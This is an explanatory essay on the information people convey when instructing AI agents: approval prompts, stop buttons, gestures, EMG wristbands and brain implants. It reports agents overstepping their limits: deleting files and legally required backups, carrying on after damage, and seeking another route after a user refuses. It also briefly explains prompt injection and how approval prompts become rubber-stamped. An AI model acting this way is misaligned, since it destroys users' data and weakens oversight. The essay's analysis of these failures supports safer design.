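Freestone is right that words alone rarely fix a single meaning, but ambiguity also depends on the listener. An agent that has read the firm's retention policy will find the same instruction less ambiguous than one that hasn't. Armies also give orders in natural language and accept the remaining risk. Freestone replies that soldiers can be held responsible and punished, but this is an argument about trust, not ambiguity. He cites historical cases but gives no measurements of how often a well-informed agent misreads an order. Formal commands would remove much of the ambiguity, but an owner who has forgotten the seven-year rule won't include it in a formal command either.

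His point about security is harder to answer. A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a sentence that an attacker plants on a web page can work as a command. This is called prompt injection. The owner can't prevent it by wording instructions carefully, because the false instruction comes from someone else.

### Options that the speaker cannot imagine

A clarifying question helps only if the person can understand the choices. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that this condition would fail for a superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than people in every respect. He sets aside whether such a system would obey and argues that people would struggle to instruct it sensibly even if it did. His argument has four premises:

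1. The system's cognitive abilities exceed ours roughly as ours exceed those of ants.
2. It has options that no human could have dreamed of, and human concepts fit them badly.
3. Success means that the system does what people want by their own concepts, and that they keep a significant degree of control.
4. Human brains stay roughly as they are.

Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could imagine, so Conitzer writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, the humans do only tasks that ants understand. They build bridges and kill anteaters, but are helpless when a disease destroys the colonies. In the second, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they start breeding them. In the third, they study in their free time and identify the fungus responsible for the disease, but go on serving the ants as before. The fourth group may only inform the ants,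 and cannot explain infection to them. The fifth may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise, so it leads infected ants away and cannot use a fungicide. The sixth may change anything except the ant hill and its surroundings, and fills the galaxy with laboratories that protect one species on one planet. In the last memoir, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and it is unclear whether the question has an answer.

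In each case the ants either lose most of the possible benefit or lose control over what happens. A faster channel makes no difference, because a message selects one of the possibilities the sender can conceive of, and speed doesn't add to them.

The second premise matters less than it seems to, because people can often judge a result in their own terms even when they can't understand the means. A patient who doesn't understand how a drug works can still ask a doctor to cure an infection, hear the main risks and refuse. But as the anteater farms show, a good result can conceal means that the person would have rejected, so the person has to be able to ask about the means and understand the answer.

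The argument therefore depends mainly on the first premise. Ants cannot acquire the concept of infection, but people acquired it and now teach it to children. Conitzer considers the reply that language, culture and help from AI could keep extending human understanding. He finds it fairly plausible but sees no basis for confidence that we can come to understand everything important, and he points out that quantum physics is still unintuitive after a century. Yet quantum physics also supports the reply, since physicists calculate reliably with a theory they cannot picture and engineers use it to build devices.

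Conitzer's conclusion follows if the gap is as wide as the one between people and ants, but nobody has shown that it will be. He suggests that many researchers have more modest systems in mind, such as AI that surpasses people only in certain abilities. People could still give such a system sensible instructions, but it would first have to explain the options, and people would take in the explanation only as fast as they can read.

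### The cost of specifying a task

Explanations, questions and corrections all take human time. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes a formula for weighing that time against the work an agent saves:

L = H / (t_planning + Σ t_interrupt + t_review)

L is the leverage of one task. H is the human working time that the agent replaces, and the lower line adds up the time a person spends specifying the task, dealing with each interruption and reviewing the result. Loosmore then assumes that every task requires a certain amount of information, which a person can supply early or late but cannot avoid supplying:

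I_task ≤ I_planning + Σ I_interrupt + I_review

The right-hand side can be larger because people repeat themselves or specify more than necessary. The time for each phase is c × I / ρ, where ρ is the rate at which useful information passes and c is a factor for overhead, such as the time it takes to resume after an interruption.

Suppose the backup job replaces four hours (14,400 seconds) of human work and requires 480 bits from the owner. The original request supplied 48 of them in 12 seconds, or 4 bits per second. Let the overhead factor be 1 for planning, 2 for interruptions and 5 for corrections afterwards, and add a minute for reading the agent's report. All these values are invented.

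| When the owner supplies the other 432 bits | Planning | Interruptions | Review | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first request | 120 s | 0 s | 60 s | 80 |
| In answers to the agent's questions | 12 s | 216 s | 60 s | 50 |
| In corrections after the work | 12 s | 0 s | 600 s | about 24 |

The ranking depends on the overhead factors, and Loosmore leaves open when early effort reduces the total. The first row also assumes that the owner knows beforehand what the agent will need, and HiL-Bench gives reason to doubt this.

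Shared memory reduces the cost. If the agent's notes already contain the retention rule and the firm's procedures, the owner doesn't have to repeat them. Loosmore expects interruptions and human review to shrink towards zero as memory grows and automated checks take over. Planning cannot shrink to zero, because some information is new to each task. This sets a ceiling on leverage:

L_max = H × ρ_in / I_novel

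Here ρ_in is the highest rate at which the person can give the agent information, and I_novel is the information that no memory could have supplied. If 80 of the 480 bits are new and the owner still conveys 4 bits per second, planning takes at least 20 seconds and leverage cannot exceed 720. Leverage can be higher for recurring tasks, since one specification serves many runs until circumstances change.

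*Leverage Laws* is a single-author framework with no measurements. Loosmore lists what is missing, including a way to measure how much of a task is new. One candidate is the entropy of the task description given everything the agent already knows. The inequality is closer to bookkeeping than to an empirical law, but it is a useful reminder that a short request may only postpone the effort.

The framework also assumes that the task succeeds, which Loosmore acknowledges as an open problem. In the original story, the owner spent 12 seconds on the request and a minute on the report, and never mentioned the seven-year rule. If H is still four hours, the leverage of that run is 200, higher than any figure in the table, even though the firm lost records it was legally required to keep.

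## Shell commands, approval prompts and other simple protocols

The agent in the backup story could have destroyed those records with one line of 41 characters:

`find /backups -type f -mtime +730 -delete`

This is a shell command. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that use such commands, defines a terminal as the layer that takes in and returns text, a shell as the program that interprets commands, and a command-line tool as a program run through a shell. This command uses the tool `find` to delete every ordinary file in the folder `/backups` whose contents last changed more than 730 days ago.

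Commands suit a language model because both the commands and the replies are text. A tool prints its results and error messages and returns an exit code, a number that is normally zero if the command succeeded. An agent that works from screenshots has to judge from a picture whether a click had any effect. Commands also suit the person in charge, because `+730` has only one reading, unlike "Fix it", and the command stays in the trace, where anyone who knows the notation can read it later.

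### Fixed meaning, uncertain effects

The syntax determines what the shell will attempt, but the result also depends on the machine, so an owner who understands every character of the command still can't tell from it what will happen. If the server holds the firm's only backups, going back ten years, the command destroys most of them. If a second disk has copies, the firm loses nothing. If someone moved the archives last month with a program that reset their dates, `find` matches no old files and deletes nothing.

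Let C be the command, S the state of the machine and E the effect. For a command that involves no chance:

H(E|C,S) = 0, but usually H(E|C) > 0

Predicting the effect requires knowing both the command and the full state. If the three situations above are equally likely, knowing only the command leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of uncertainty.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents that mishandled files or could have done so. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell interprets that character as the user's home directory unless the command marks it as literal, so the agent deleted the home directory. Another example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The agents were often no better informed than their users. In 68 percent of the reports that made the agent's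 reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Because people report failures rather than successes, the reports don't show how often agents cause harm, but they do show that reading a command is a poor way to learn its effect.

### The terminal as a shared medium

De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, argues that the most effective and popular agent tools are text-based for good reasons. The terminal and the model both work in text, so nothing has to translate between them. The terminal is transparent, because requests, explanations, commands, results and approval questions all appear in one stream. It is also now easy to start using, since people can type a request in English and leave the syntax to the agent.

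De Masi cites two results on the match between model and terminal. A specially designed text interface beat the default shell by 10.7 percentage points on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects. Agents that acted by writing code had success rates up to 20 percent higher than agents that wrote each call in JSON, a structured format, by giving a tool's name and settings.

Both results date from 2024. The 10.7-point difference comes from *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of the problems. Its interface had a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, a search that returned at most 50 results and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. The agent solved 18.0 percent of the problems with this interface and 7.3 percent with the ordinary shell. But the agent with the new interface had also seen a worked demonstration,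 and the shell agent hadn't. When both had one, the shell agent solved 11.0 percent, which cuts the gap to 7 points. Both interfaces were text, so the comparison can't show that text is better than a screen.

The 20 percent figure comes from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, GPT-4 succeeded in 74.4 percent when it wrote Python, 53.7 percent when it wrote calls as formatted text and 52.4 percent when it used JSON. Code can repeat a step for every item in a list and pass one tool's output to the next within a single action, whereas the other formats need a separate action for each call. The advantage mostly disappeared for single calls, and this version of GPT-4 did better with JSON than with Python.

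Newer models give different results. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of office tasks. In the table of average scores, Bash is a widely used shell, and a tool catalogue is a fixed list of functions such as "send a message".

| What the agent could use | Software company tasks, Opus 4.8 | Software company tasks, GPT-5.5 | Professional analysis, Opus 4.8 | Professional analysis, GPT-5.5 |
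|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool catalogue, one call at a time | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs restricted to the catalogue | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Bash and the catalogue | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Bash alone | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

Adding designed tools to the shell brought no detectable gain, and writing code over a fixed catalogue helped in only one of four comparisons. The team wrote the software company's catalogue itself, so a better one might close some of the gap. Still, the exact 2024 figures have become weak evidence, and while there is more support for the claim that models work well in text, there is less for the claim that they need a special text interface. The SWE-bench team itself now ranks models that have only a bash shell.

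Agents don't always do better with text commands than with a screen. De Masi cites a 2024 test in which the best screen-operating agent completed 12 percent of desktop tasks, but screen agents have improved a great deal since. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks. The best screen agent completed 59.1 percent and the best command-line agent 48.2 percent. The command-line agents could change files only through ready-made commands for each application, and many necessary commands were missing. When the team added the missing commands, the figure rose to 69.3 percent, but this is best read as an upper bound because the team used the test's own checks as a guide. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 could also use bash and Python freely, and it still passed fewer tasks by command line (67.2 percent) than by screen (73.0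 percent), though it took 141 seconds per task by command line and 622 by screen. The terminal's advantage seems to depend on how much of the job the software exposes as text.

*ClawGUI* (2026) opposes De Masi's case for transparency, calling command-line operations opaque to users, who cannot observe them or step in. Which view is right depends on the user. A programmer who watches the commands can follow `find` and its options. An accountant probably can't, but would understand a cursor dragging a folder called "2021 accounts" to the bin. Files in the bin can also be restored, but `-delete` bypasses it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out more generally that a command line gives cleaner feedback than a screenshot, but its actions are far more consequential and harder to reverse.

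The low barrier has a similar limit, because it applies to typing but not to reading. An owner can write "make some room on the disk" in English, but the command that comes back is in a notation he or she may never have learned. De Masi acknowledges that the argument draws mainly on software work, and proposes an experiment in which people oversee the same task through a text stream and through a screen replay. Until someone runs that experiment, transparency is the least well supported of the three claims.

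### What one approval carries

Many agents stop before a risky command and ask the user to approve it. If p is the share of prompts that the user approves, the average information in one answer is at most the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An approval rate of 50 percent gives 1 bit per answer. A rate of, say, 95 percent gives 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. These are upper limits, which an answer reaches only if the action fully determines it. If the person clicks "yes" without looking, or refuses one prompt in twenty at random, the answer carries no information about the action.

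Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives actual rates for the company's coding agent, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier rate.

| What the user answers | Approved | Most that one answer can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt, earlier figure | 93% | 0.37 bits |
| Permission prompt, August 2026 | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| Plan for a whole task | 61% | 0.96 bits |

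If a person takes five seconds to read and answer a permission prompt, and the answer carries 0.19 bits, they communicate at about 0.04 bits per second, compared with the roughly 10 bits per second a person can produce.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. Telling careful approval from habit requires planting commands that should be refused. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who were shown a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in the session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

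If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, and people refuse 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and 3 percent of safe ones, the mutual information between the danger and the answer is roughly 0.0015 bits per prompt. A perfect reviewer would convey 0.08 bits, so these answers resolve about 2 percent of the uncertainty over whether a command is dangerous. The rest of the 0.19 bits in each answer reflects other things, such as taste, caution or mistaken keypresses.

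The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also had a reason to make manual review look bad, because it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But the decline over a session fits other evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), code reviewers' approval rate for agents' work rose by 14.5 points as they gained experience. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that when approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its official settings state. It recommends testing reviewers with planted proposals and recording how long people take to answer and how often they refuse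 or edit.

Approval prompts often give the user little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only "Allow this action?" Even an attentive owner who saw the `find` command would have had to guess how many files it would remove.

An approval or a refusal can also convey less than it appears to. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from OpenAI's Codex with an option to approve a long script and never be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files. One click then approves future commands that the user hasn't seen. A refusal blocks only one command, but the user usually objects to the effect, and `rm`, `unlink` or a line of Python can delete the same file. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way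 to do the task after a refusal.

A better prompt would describe a command's effects. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen a list of the files it added, altered, renamed or deleted. The agent sees the effects too. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. In the backup story, the owner would have seen a list of deleted archives from past years before losing any of them. The disk would have stayed full until the owner decided, so the agent would have had to raise the problem anyway. The owner's answer would still carry at most one bit, but it would be about whether to delete those archives.

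A plan also gives people more to judge, which may be why they reject 39 percent of plans. Not all of those rejections concern safety, since a user may prefer another approach. A plan that includes "free up disk space" also doesn't specify how the agent will do it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

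### Ratings and the stop button

The formula for an approval also applies to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If users give a thumbs-up 90 percent of the time, each rating carries at most 0.47 bits. A choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit, and a full ranking of four answers at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. A five-star rating can carry log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, but only if all five ratings are equally common. If 80 percent of users give five stars and the rest are split evenly among the other four ratings, the maximum drops to 1.1 bits.

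Collecting many ratings makes up for this. A thousand thumbs can carry up to 1,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of English, and people can give them without putting their reasons into words. But ratings measure only the rater's reaction to what the rater saw. The owner of the accounting firm, having read that the backup worked, would have given the agent a thumbs-up. So would a thousand owners who had read the same report, and a developer who trained a model on their ratings would have rewarded the deletion.

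A stop button also has two states. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, states that new Claude Code users interrupt it in 5 percent of turns and more experienced users in around 9 percent. Whether a user interrupts therefore conveys at most 0.29 bits per turn for new users and 0.44 bits for experienced ones. Experienced users also approve fewer actions individually, so they rely more on interrupting.

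A signal this small can be enough because stopping requires so little of the receiver. A person halting an agent only has to choose between "continue" and "stop", whereas redirecting it to one of 1,000 equally likely plans takes about 10 bits. Both sides agreed beforehand what the button means, and the software can cut off the agent's access to its tools whether or not the model understands why. A one-bit message is also easy to protect against noise. If a line garbles one signal in a hundred, sending it three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to about 3 in 10,000.

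Almost all of the difficulty in using a stop button lies in knowing when to press it. The person first has to read what the agent is doing, which is slower than pressing a button, and may not finish in time. The `find` command might finish in less than a second, long before anyone could read it. An approval prompt avoids this problem because the agent does nothing until the person responds, whereas an agent with a stop button keeps going until someone presses it. Prompts therefore make sense for actions that nobody can undo, and a stop button is enough where a few more seconds of work do no lasting harm. Stopping partway through some jobs, such as moving a database, can itself be harmful, so a good stop procedure may have to finish or reverse the current step.

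### A symbolic language or plain text

In *How Should We Talk to AIs?*, Stephen Wolfram argued in 2015 that people and AIs need a language that combines the exactness of buttons, which can express almost nothing, with the range of English, which is inexact. He proposed the Wolfram Language, a programming language he had spent decades developing. He admitted that he might see it as the solution because it was the tool he had.

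Wolfram thinks English works for short questions, for names such as "moons of Pluto", and for simple goals given to an AI that has shared a person's experiences, but fails for anything complicated. Even a simple algorithm described in English reads like a legal contract, and explaining it in a dialogue would soon become frustrating. Traditional programming languages are exact, but they describe what the computer does in small steps. The Wolfram Language starts instead from operations that people already understand, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of places, and has built-in knowledge about cities, films and animals. Each listener has to interpret an English sentence for itself, whereas a machine can execute a symbolic expression directly and get the same result every time. Wolfram also expects AIs to form concepts that no human language has words for, and thinks a symbolic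 language could incorporate them more easily than English could.

Contrary to Wolfram's prediction about dialogue, people outside software jobs now get working code by asking for it in English, as the Claude Code sessions showed. This happened without the wave of computer literacy he imagined. An exact language would not have removed the uncertainty about effects either, as the `find` command shows. Wolfram noted that nobody can determine in advance everything a powerful system will do, and that his language still lacked ways to represent people's beliefs and mental states.

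Wolfram was right in another respect, because formal language has not gone away. Agents translate English requests into bash and Python before carrying them out. His question-answering system, Wolfram|Alpha, was already converting questions into Wolfram Language in 2015. The model now writes the formal code that the machine runs, and most users never look at it.

Exact rules that people can read are useful for setting limits, though. Zhong and colleagues' filesystem lets a user attach a rule to a folder, and the rule holds whichever command the agent tries. The accounting firm would need a slightly richer rule: "in `/backups`, delete nothing less than seven years old." This is short enough for an accountant to check and exact enough for a machine to enforce. An agent could draft it from the firm's written retention policy, and the owner would then approve one line instead of several hundred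 commands.

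## Pointing, gesture and muscle signals

The seven-year rule has to be put into words, because it covers files that nobody is looking at and some that don't exist yet. Many other instructions concern one visible thing, and for those pointing often works better than describing. If the owner of the accounting firm notices the drop on the chart of disk usage, pointing at it and asking "What happened there?" is enough. On a four-hour chart, pointing to one of the 240 minutes conveys up to log₂ 240, or about 7.9 bits.

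Hands can also show a shape or a path. If the owner draws an irregular outline around some files on a map of the disk, and the line passes through 20 points that could each lie in any of 32 positions, the outline carries at most 100 bits. The true figure is lower because each point on a smooth line can be partly predicted from its neighbours. About 20 words of English carry 100 bits, but few people could describe such an outline in that many words.

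### "Put that there"

*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes a room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where a user sat about eight feet from a wall-sized screen and moved coloured shapes around by voice and gesture. A magnetic sensor on the user's wrist tracked where the arm pointed, and a small white cross marked that spot on the screen. The speech recogniser had a vocabulary of up to 120 words.

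Without pointing, the user could say "Move the blue triangle to the right of the green square." Pointing at the triangle shortened this to "Move that to the right of the green square", and pointing at the destination as well shortened it to "Put that there." The words "that" and "there" have no fixed referent, so the user has to point each time to show what they mean. But the user doesn't need to know what the object is called, or to have a landmark like the green square near the destination.

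Speech also helps a system interpret pointing. A wrist sensor produces a continuous stream of positions, most of which the user doesn't intend as input. Bolt's system used the position at the moment the user said "there", so the word worked like a button. The user could say "Create a blue square", take time to find the right spot, and then say "there". Gaze selection has the same timing problem, because people also look at things just to read them. A gaze interface therefore needs a second signal, such as a word or a pinch, to show when the user is making a selection.

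When the system registered an item, the item's colour faded briefly, so the user could see that the pointing had worked. *Put-that-there*, a later account by Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, describes a version that asked the user aloud about ambiguous input. Pointing was unusually clear in Bolt's room because the shapes didn't contain or represent anything else. Someone pointing at a folder called "2021 accounts" could mean the folder, one of its files or everything from that year, and the listener needs common ground to tell which.

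### The bits in a pointing movement

Pointing takes longer when the target is small or far away. The psychologist Paul Fitts found a regular pattern in this, which Vertegaal, Tarun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Inference*, give in a later form:

MT = a + b log₂(A/W + 1)

MT is the movement time, A the distance to the target and W the target's width. Researchers find a and b by timing people as they use a particular device. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits. For a button 32 pixels wide at a distance of 512 pixels, it is log₂(512/32 + 1) = log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. A person who hits the button in one second has a pointing rate of about 4.1 bits per second. Halving the button's width or doubling its distance raises the difficulty to about 5 bits.

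The formula for Fitts's law resembles Shannon's for a noisy line, with distance in place of signal and width in place of noise. Vertegaal and colleagues stress that Fitts's law predicts a time, while Shannon's formula gives a capacity.

These bits measure how precise the movement was, which can differ greatly from how much the receiver learns. If the 32-pixel button is marked "Approve" and the user approves 97 percent of requests, the click takes 4.1 bits of aiming but conveys at most 0.19 bits about the decision. Rapid arm movements between two small targets reach 10 to 12 bits per second, but an observer who already knows where the targets are learns very little from each movement.

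### When people gesture

People often gesture while they talk, mostly without pointing at objects. Pagán Cánovas, Valenzuela and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the speech-gesture relation with massive multimodal datasets*, searched American television news for phrases about time, such as "back then", "near future" and "from beginning to end". Speakers gestured in 69 percent of the 1,849 clips that showed their hands clearly. In 50 percent of the clips, the gesture clearly matched the phrase's meaning, as when a speaker stretched an arm forward while saying "way distant future".

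Speakers gestured more often with rarer phrases. A phrase's frequency in spoken English accounted for about half of the variation in gesture rates between phrases (R² = 0.52). Pagán Cánovas and colleagues conclude that speakers add gesture as a second signal when the words are harder to predict and save the effort otherwise.

The evidence that the gestures inform anyone is weaker. The team counted gestures but didn't test what viewers understood, and they mention earlier work showing that people also gesture when the listener can't see them. An arm stretched forward during "distant future" mostly repeats the phrase, so a transcript loses little by omitting it. But a transcript of "Put that there" is useless without a record of where the speaker pointed. An AI system that takes spoken input therefore needs a camera or sensor mainly when the user refers to something in view.

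### Gesture commands and sign languages

Devices controlled by gestures usually recognise only a few. Meta (2025) sells glasses with a small built-in screen and a wristband that picks up muscle signals. The wearer swipes a thumb left or right to move through music, or pinches two fingers and turns the wrist to change the volume. Each gesture has one agreed meaning, like a diver's hand signs. If a device recognises seven gestures, each conveys at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

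Sign languages also use the hands, but they are full languages. Haluts, Trippa and colleagues (2020), in *Professional or Amateur?*, explain that signs consist of meaningless elements, much as spoken words consist of sounds. The main elements are handshape, movement and location, and changing one can produce a different sign, just as changing one sound turns "road" into "load". Israeli Sign Language has 25 distinctive handshapes, plus four borrowed from its finger alphabet, and five major locations. The 25 handshapes and five locations allow 125 combinations, or about 7 bits, before counting movement. This is an upper limit, because many combinations are not signs.

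Signers produce these elements largely at the same time, whereas speakers produce sounds one after another. This should help signers keep pace with speakers, even though arms move more slowly than tongues.

The larger difference is that signers combine signs into sentences. A signer could give the agent the seven-year rule, explain the law behind it and add an exception for duplicate files. Swipes and pinches have no grammar for this, however quickly the user makes them. Recognising seven gestures reliably is a far smaller problem than understanding a signer.

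### Reading muscles at the wrist

Cameras cannot track a hand in a pocket or in the dark. A wristband can instead record the electrical activity of the muscles that move the hand, a method called surface electromyography. Kaifosh and Reardon developed such a band with a large team at Meta and describe it in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (2025). It has 48 electrode pins that form 16 channels, and it samples each channel 2,000 times a second.

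The main difficulty was making one decoder work for everyone, because the same gesture produces different signals in different people, and even in one person after taking the band off and putting it back on. The team trained separate models for 100 people, and for 98 percent of them, their own model worked better than anyone else's. The team then trained shared models on data from 162 to 6,627 people, depending on the task, and tested them on new people without any calibration. Every participant in these tests completed every trial, with 17 moving a cursor by turning the wrist, 24 making thumb swipes, taps and pinches, and 20 writing prompted phrases with their fingers held together as if around a pen.

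The table compares the median results with other ways of doing the same job.

| Task | Wristband | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Move a cursor to a target | 1.51 s | Laptop trackpad 0.68 s; wrist movement tracked by cameras 0.96 s |
| Make the requested gesture | 0.88 per second | Game controller 1.45 per second |
| Write a phrase | 20.9 words a minute | Finger on a surface 25.1; phone keyboard 36 |

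For targets of equal difficulty, throughput is inversely proportional to time, so the wristband's throughput was about 45 percent of the trackpad's. The wristband was slower partly because turning a wrist in the air takes longer than using a trackpad, even when cameras measure the angle, and partly because decoding the muscle signals adds another half second. The trackpad users had already practised the task, which probably widened the gap. The gesture task had seven possible actions, so the wristband carried at most 2.5 bits per second and the game controller at most 4.1.

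Handwriting with the band carries about 1.7 bits per second at 1 bit per letter, the same measure that gives a skilled typist 10. Kaifosh and Reardon report a higher rate, 528 bits per minute or 8.8 per second, but their figure works out at about 5 bits per character, which treats letters as almost unpredictable. The owner's 48-character request about the backup would take about 28 seconds to write with the band, compared with 12 seconds to type and three to say.

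The median character error rate was 6.6 percent during practice and between 3.9 and 4.6 percent afterwards, so the request would contain about two mistakes. A language model could correct most of these from context, because English is redundant. Digits lack this redundancy, so the model could not tell from the sentence that "keep 7 years" had come out as "keep 1 year". Training the decoder further on 20 minutes of a person's own writing reduced errors by 16 percent, and people for whom the shared model worked badly gained most.

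These results come from short sessions in which a supervisor coached some participants, and performance might improve with practice. The training data came from able-bodied people, so it is unclear how well the shared models would work for people with impaired movement. The band's main advantage is that it is always within reach and leaves the hands free. It also needs no surgery, unlike the implanted devices that have so far given the fastest communication from neural signals.

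Handwriting reached customers later than the other gestures. According to heise online's *Meta Ray-Ban Display finally support neural handwriting recognition*, it was missing when the Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses went on sale in September 2025. Digital Trends' *Meta's Ray-Ban Display now types messages from your finger movements* (2026) reports that every owner could use it by May 2026. Meta has also let early testers in the United States and Canada write questions and commands to its AI assistant with a fingertip when they can't speak aloud. This lets people instruct an AI system in words in more situations, though more slowly than by typing or talking.

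### Supervising an agent by hand

Suppose the accounting firm's agent shows a list of folders it plans to delete. The owner could point at "2021 accounts" and swipe to keep it, which is quicker than typing its full path. The owner could also turn a wrist to set how much disk space the agent may free, and the list would grow or shrink to match. Kaifosh and Reardon demonstrated accurate continuous control in only one dimension, which is enough to set a single limit like this.

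A gesture could also let an owner who is away from the keyboard stop the agent, if they notice the problem in time. The choice of gesture matters because in the tests, 5.7 percent of attempts to hold the index finger against the thumb registered as a hold with the middle finger, though some of these were the user's own mistakes. If the first gesture meant "stop" and the second meant "approve", about one stop in 18 would have the opposite effect. Designers can avoid this by using very different gestures for opposite commands.

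When the owner swipes "2021 accounts" off the list, the agent learns that this folder should stay, but not why. The law may require the firm to keep it, a client may have a dispute under way, the folder may hold the only copy, or the owner may want to look through it first. Each reason implies a different treatment of the other folders, and if all four are equally likely, the agent still needs 2 bits of information to know which one applies.

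The agent could list the four reasons and let the owner point at one, which would supply the missing 2 bits. The same method could find a cut-off date. But this works only if the agent has already thought of the right reason, or has guessed that the age of the files matters. Otherwise the owner needs a sentence to bring up something that isn't on the screen. It may be quickest to combine pointing with speech, as Bolt's users did. The owner could point at the folder and say, "Keep everything like that for seven years, unless it's a duplicate."

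## Brain-computer interfaces

Speaking and pointing need working muscles. A brain-computer interface (BCI) can pick up the brain's signals before they reach any muscle. Surgeons have implanted BCIs in only a few hundred people, and most of the research aims to restore lost speech or movement. Some of the companies involved also want to let healthy people communicate with AI systems faster than hands and voices allow.

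### The merger argument

The best-known advocate of this idea is Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. He starts his argument from how little people tell machines. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. That is plausible, because at the 4 bits per word that Bergey and DeDeo measured in conversation, a person would have to say more than 21,000 words a day to average one bit per second.

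Musk says AI systems can communicate at terabits per second. Fortune (2024) reports his prediction that an AI would get "bored" waiting for people: "It's like talking to a tree." He wants to close the gap by connecting the brain directly to the machine. This assumes that the brain has much more to express than the hands and mouth can convey. If so, output should grow as engineers add electrodes. Musk told the podcast in 2024 that he expected 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit in five years. People could then keep pace with AI and form what he calls a symbiosis with it.

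The comparison of rates uses "bandwidth" in two senses. Terabits per second is the capacity of a data link, whereas less than one bit per second is how much a person actually says, averaged over a day that includes sleep. People who are asleep or have nothing to ask would send nothing through any interface, so the argument depends on the assumption about the body.

OpenAI makes a more modest case. *Investing in Merge Labs* (January 2026) announced that the company was funding a BCI start-up that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had co-founded in a personal capacity. It argues that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain "a more direct way to express intent". On this argument, a BCI would be useful if it saved people some of the effort of conveying what they want, even if they couldn't match an AI's speed. OpenAI expects AI software to help by interpreting "limited and noisy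 signals". The announcement also promises "much higher bandwidth", but gives no figure or data.

### From electrodes to words

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man who used a brain implant to speak and control a cursor at home for more than 3,800 hours. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and few people could understand his speech. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell.

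Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes in the area of Harrell's brain that controls the speech muscles. Neurons there still send commands when he tries to talk. Matthew Willsey, a neurosurgeon who works on another implant, explains in News India Times' *She lost her voice* that the device can detect an attempt to form a "p" even if the mouth fails to form it.

Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. A neuron that fires nearby causes a brief spike. The software counts these spikes, measures the strength of the signal and passes both numbers for each electrode to a neural network every 20 milliseconds. The network has learned from Harrell's earlier sentences which patterns accompany which speech sounds. Every 80 milliseconds it calculates a probability for each of 39 English sounds, for silence and for a "blank" that helps align the sounds in time. Language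 models then search for the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen while Harrell is speaking. About 1.8 seconds after he stops, the system finalizes the sentence, which it can read aloud in a copy of his former voice.

| Stage | Output | Amount per second |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Voltage readings | 7.68 million readings |
| Signal processing | Spike counts and signal strength | 25,600 numbers |
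| Neural network | Probabilities of speech sounds | about 510 numbers |
| Language models | Words, at Harrell's everyday speed | 0.93 words, or about 5 bits |

Such a wide recording is useful even though it yields so few bits. As Jiang notes, the relevant activity is noisy and spread over many neurons, so it may take a lot of data to recover even a slow stream of choices reliably.

The language models correct many errors, but those that remain can read like normal English. One decoded sentence was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which Harrell rated as mostly correct. An AI agent given an instruction with this kind of error might not detect it.

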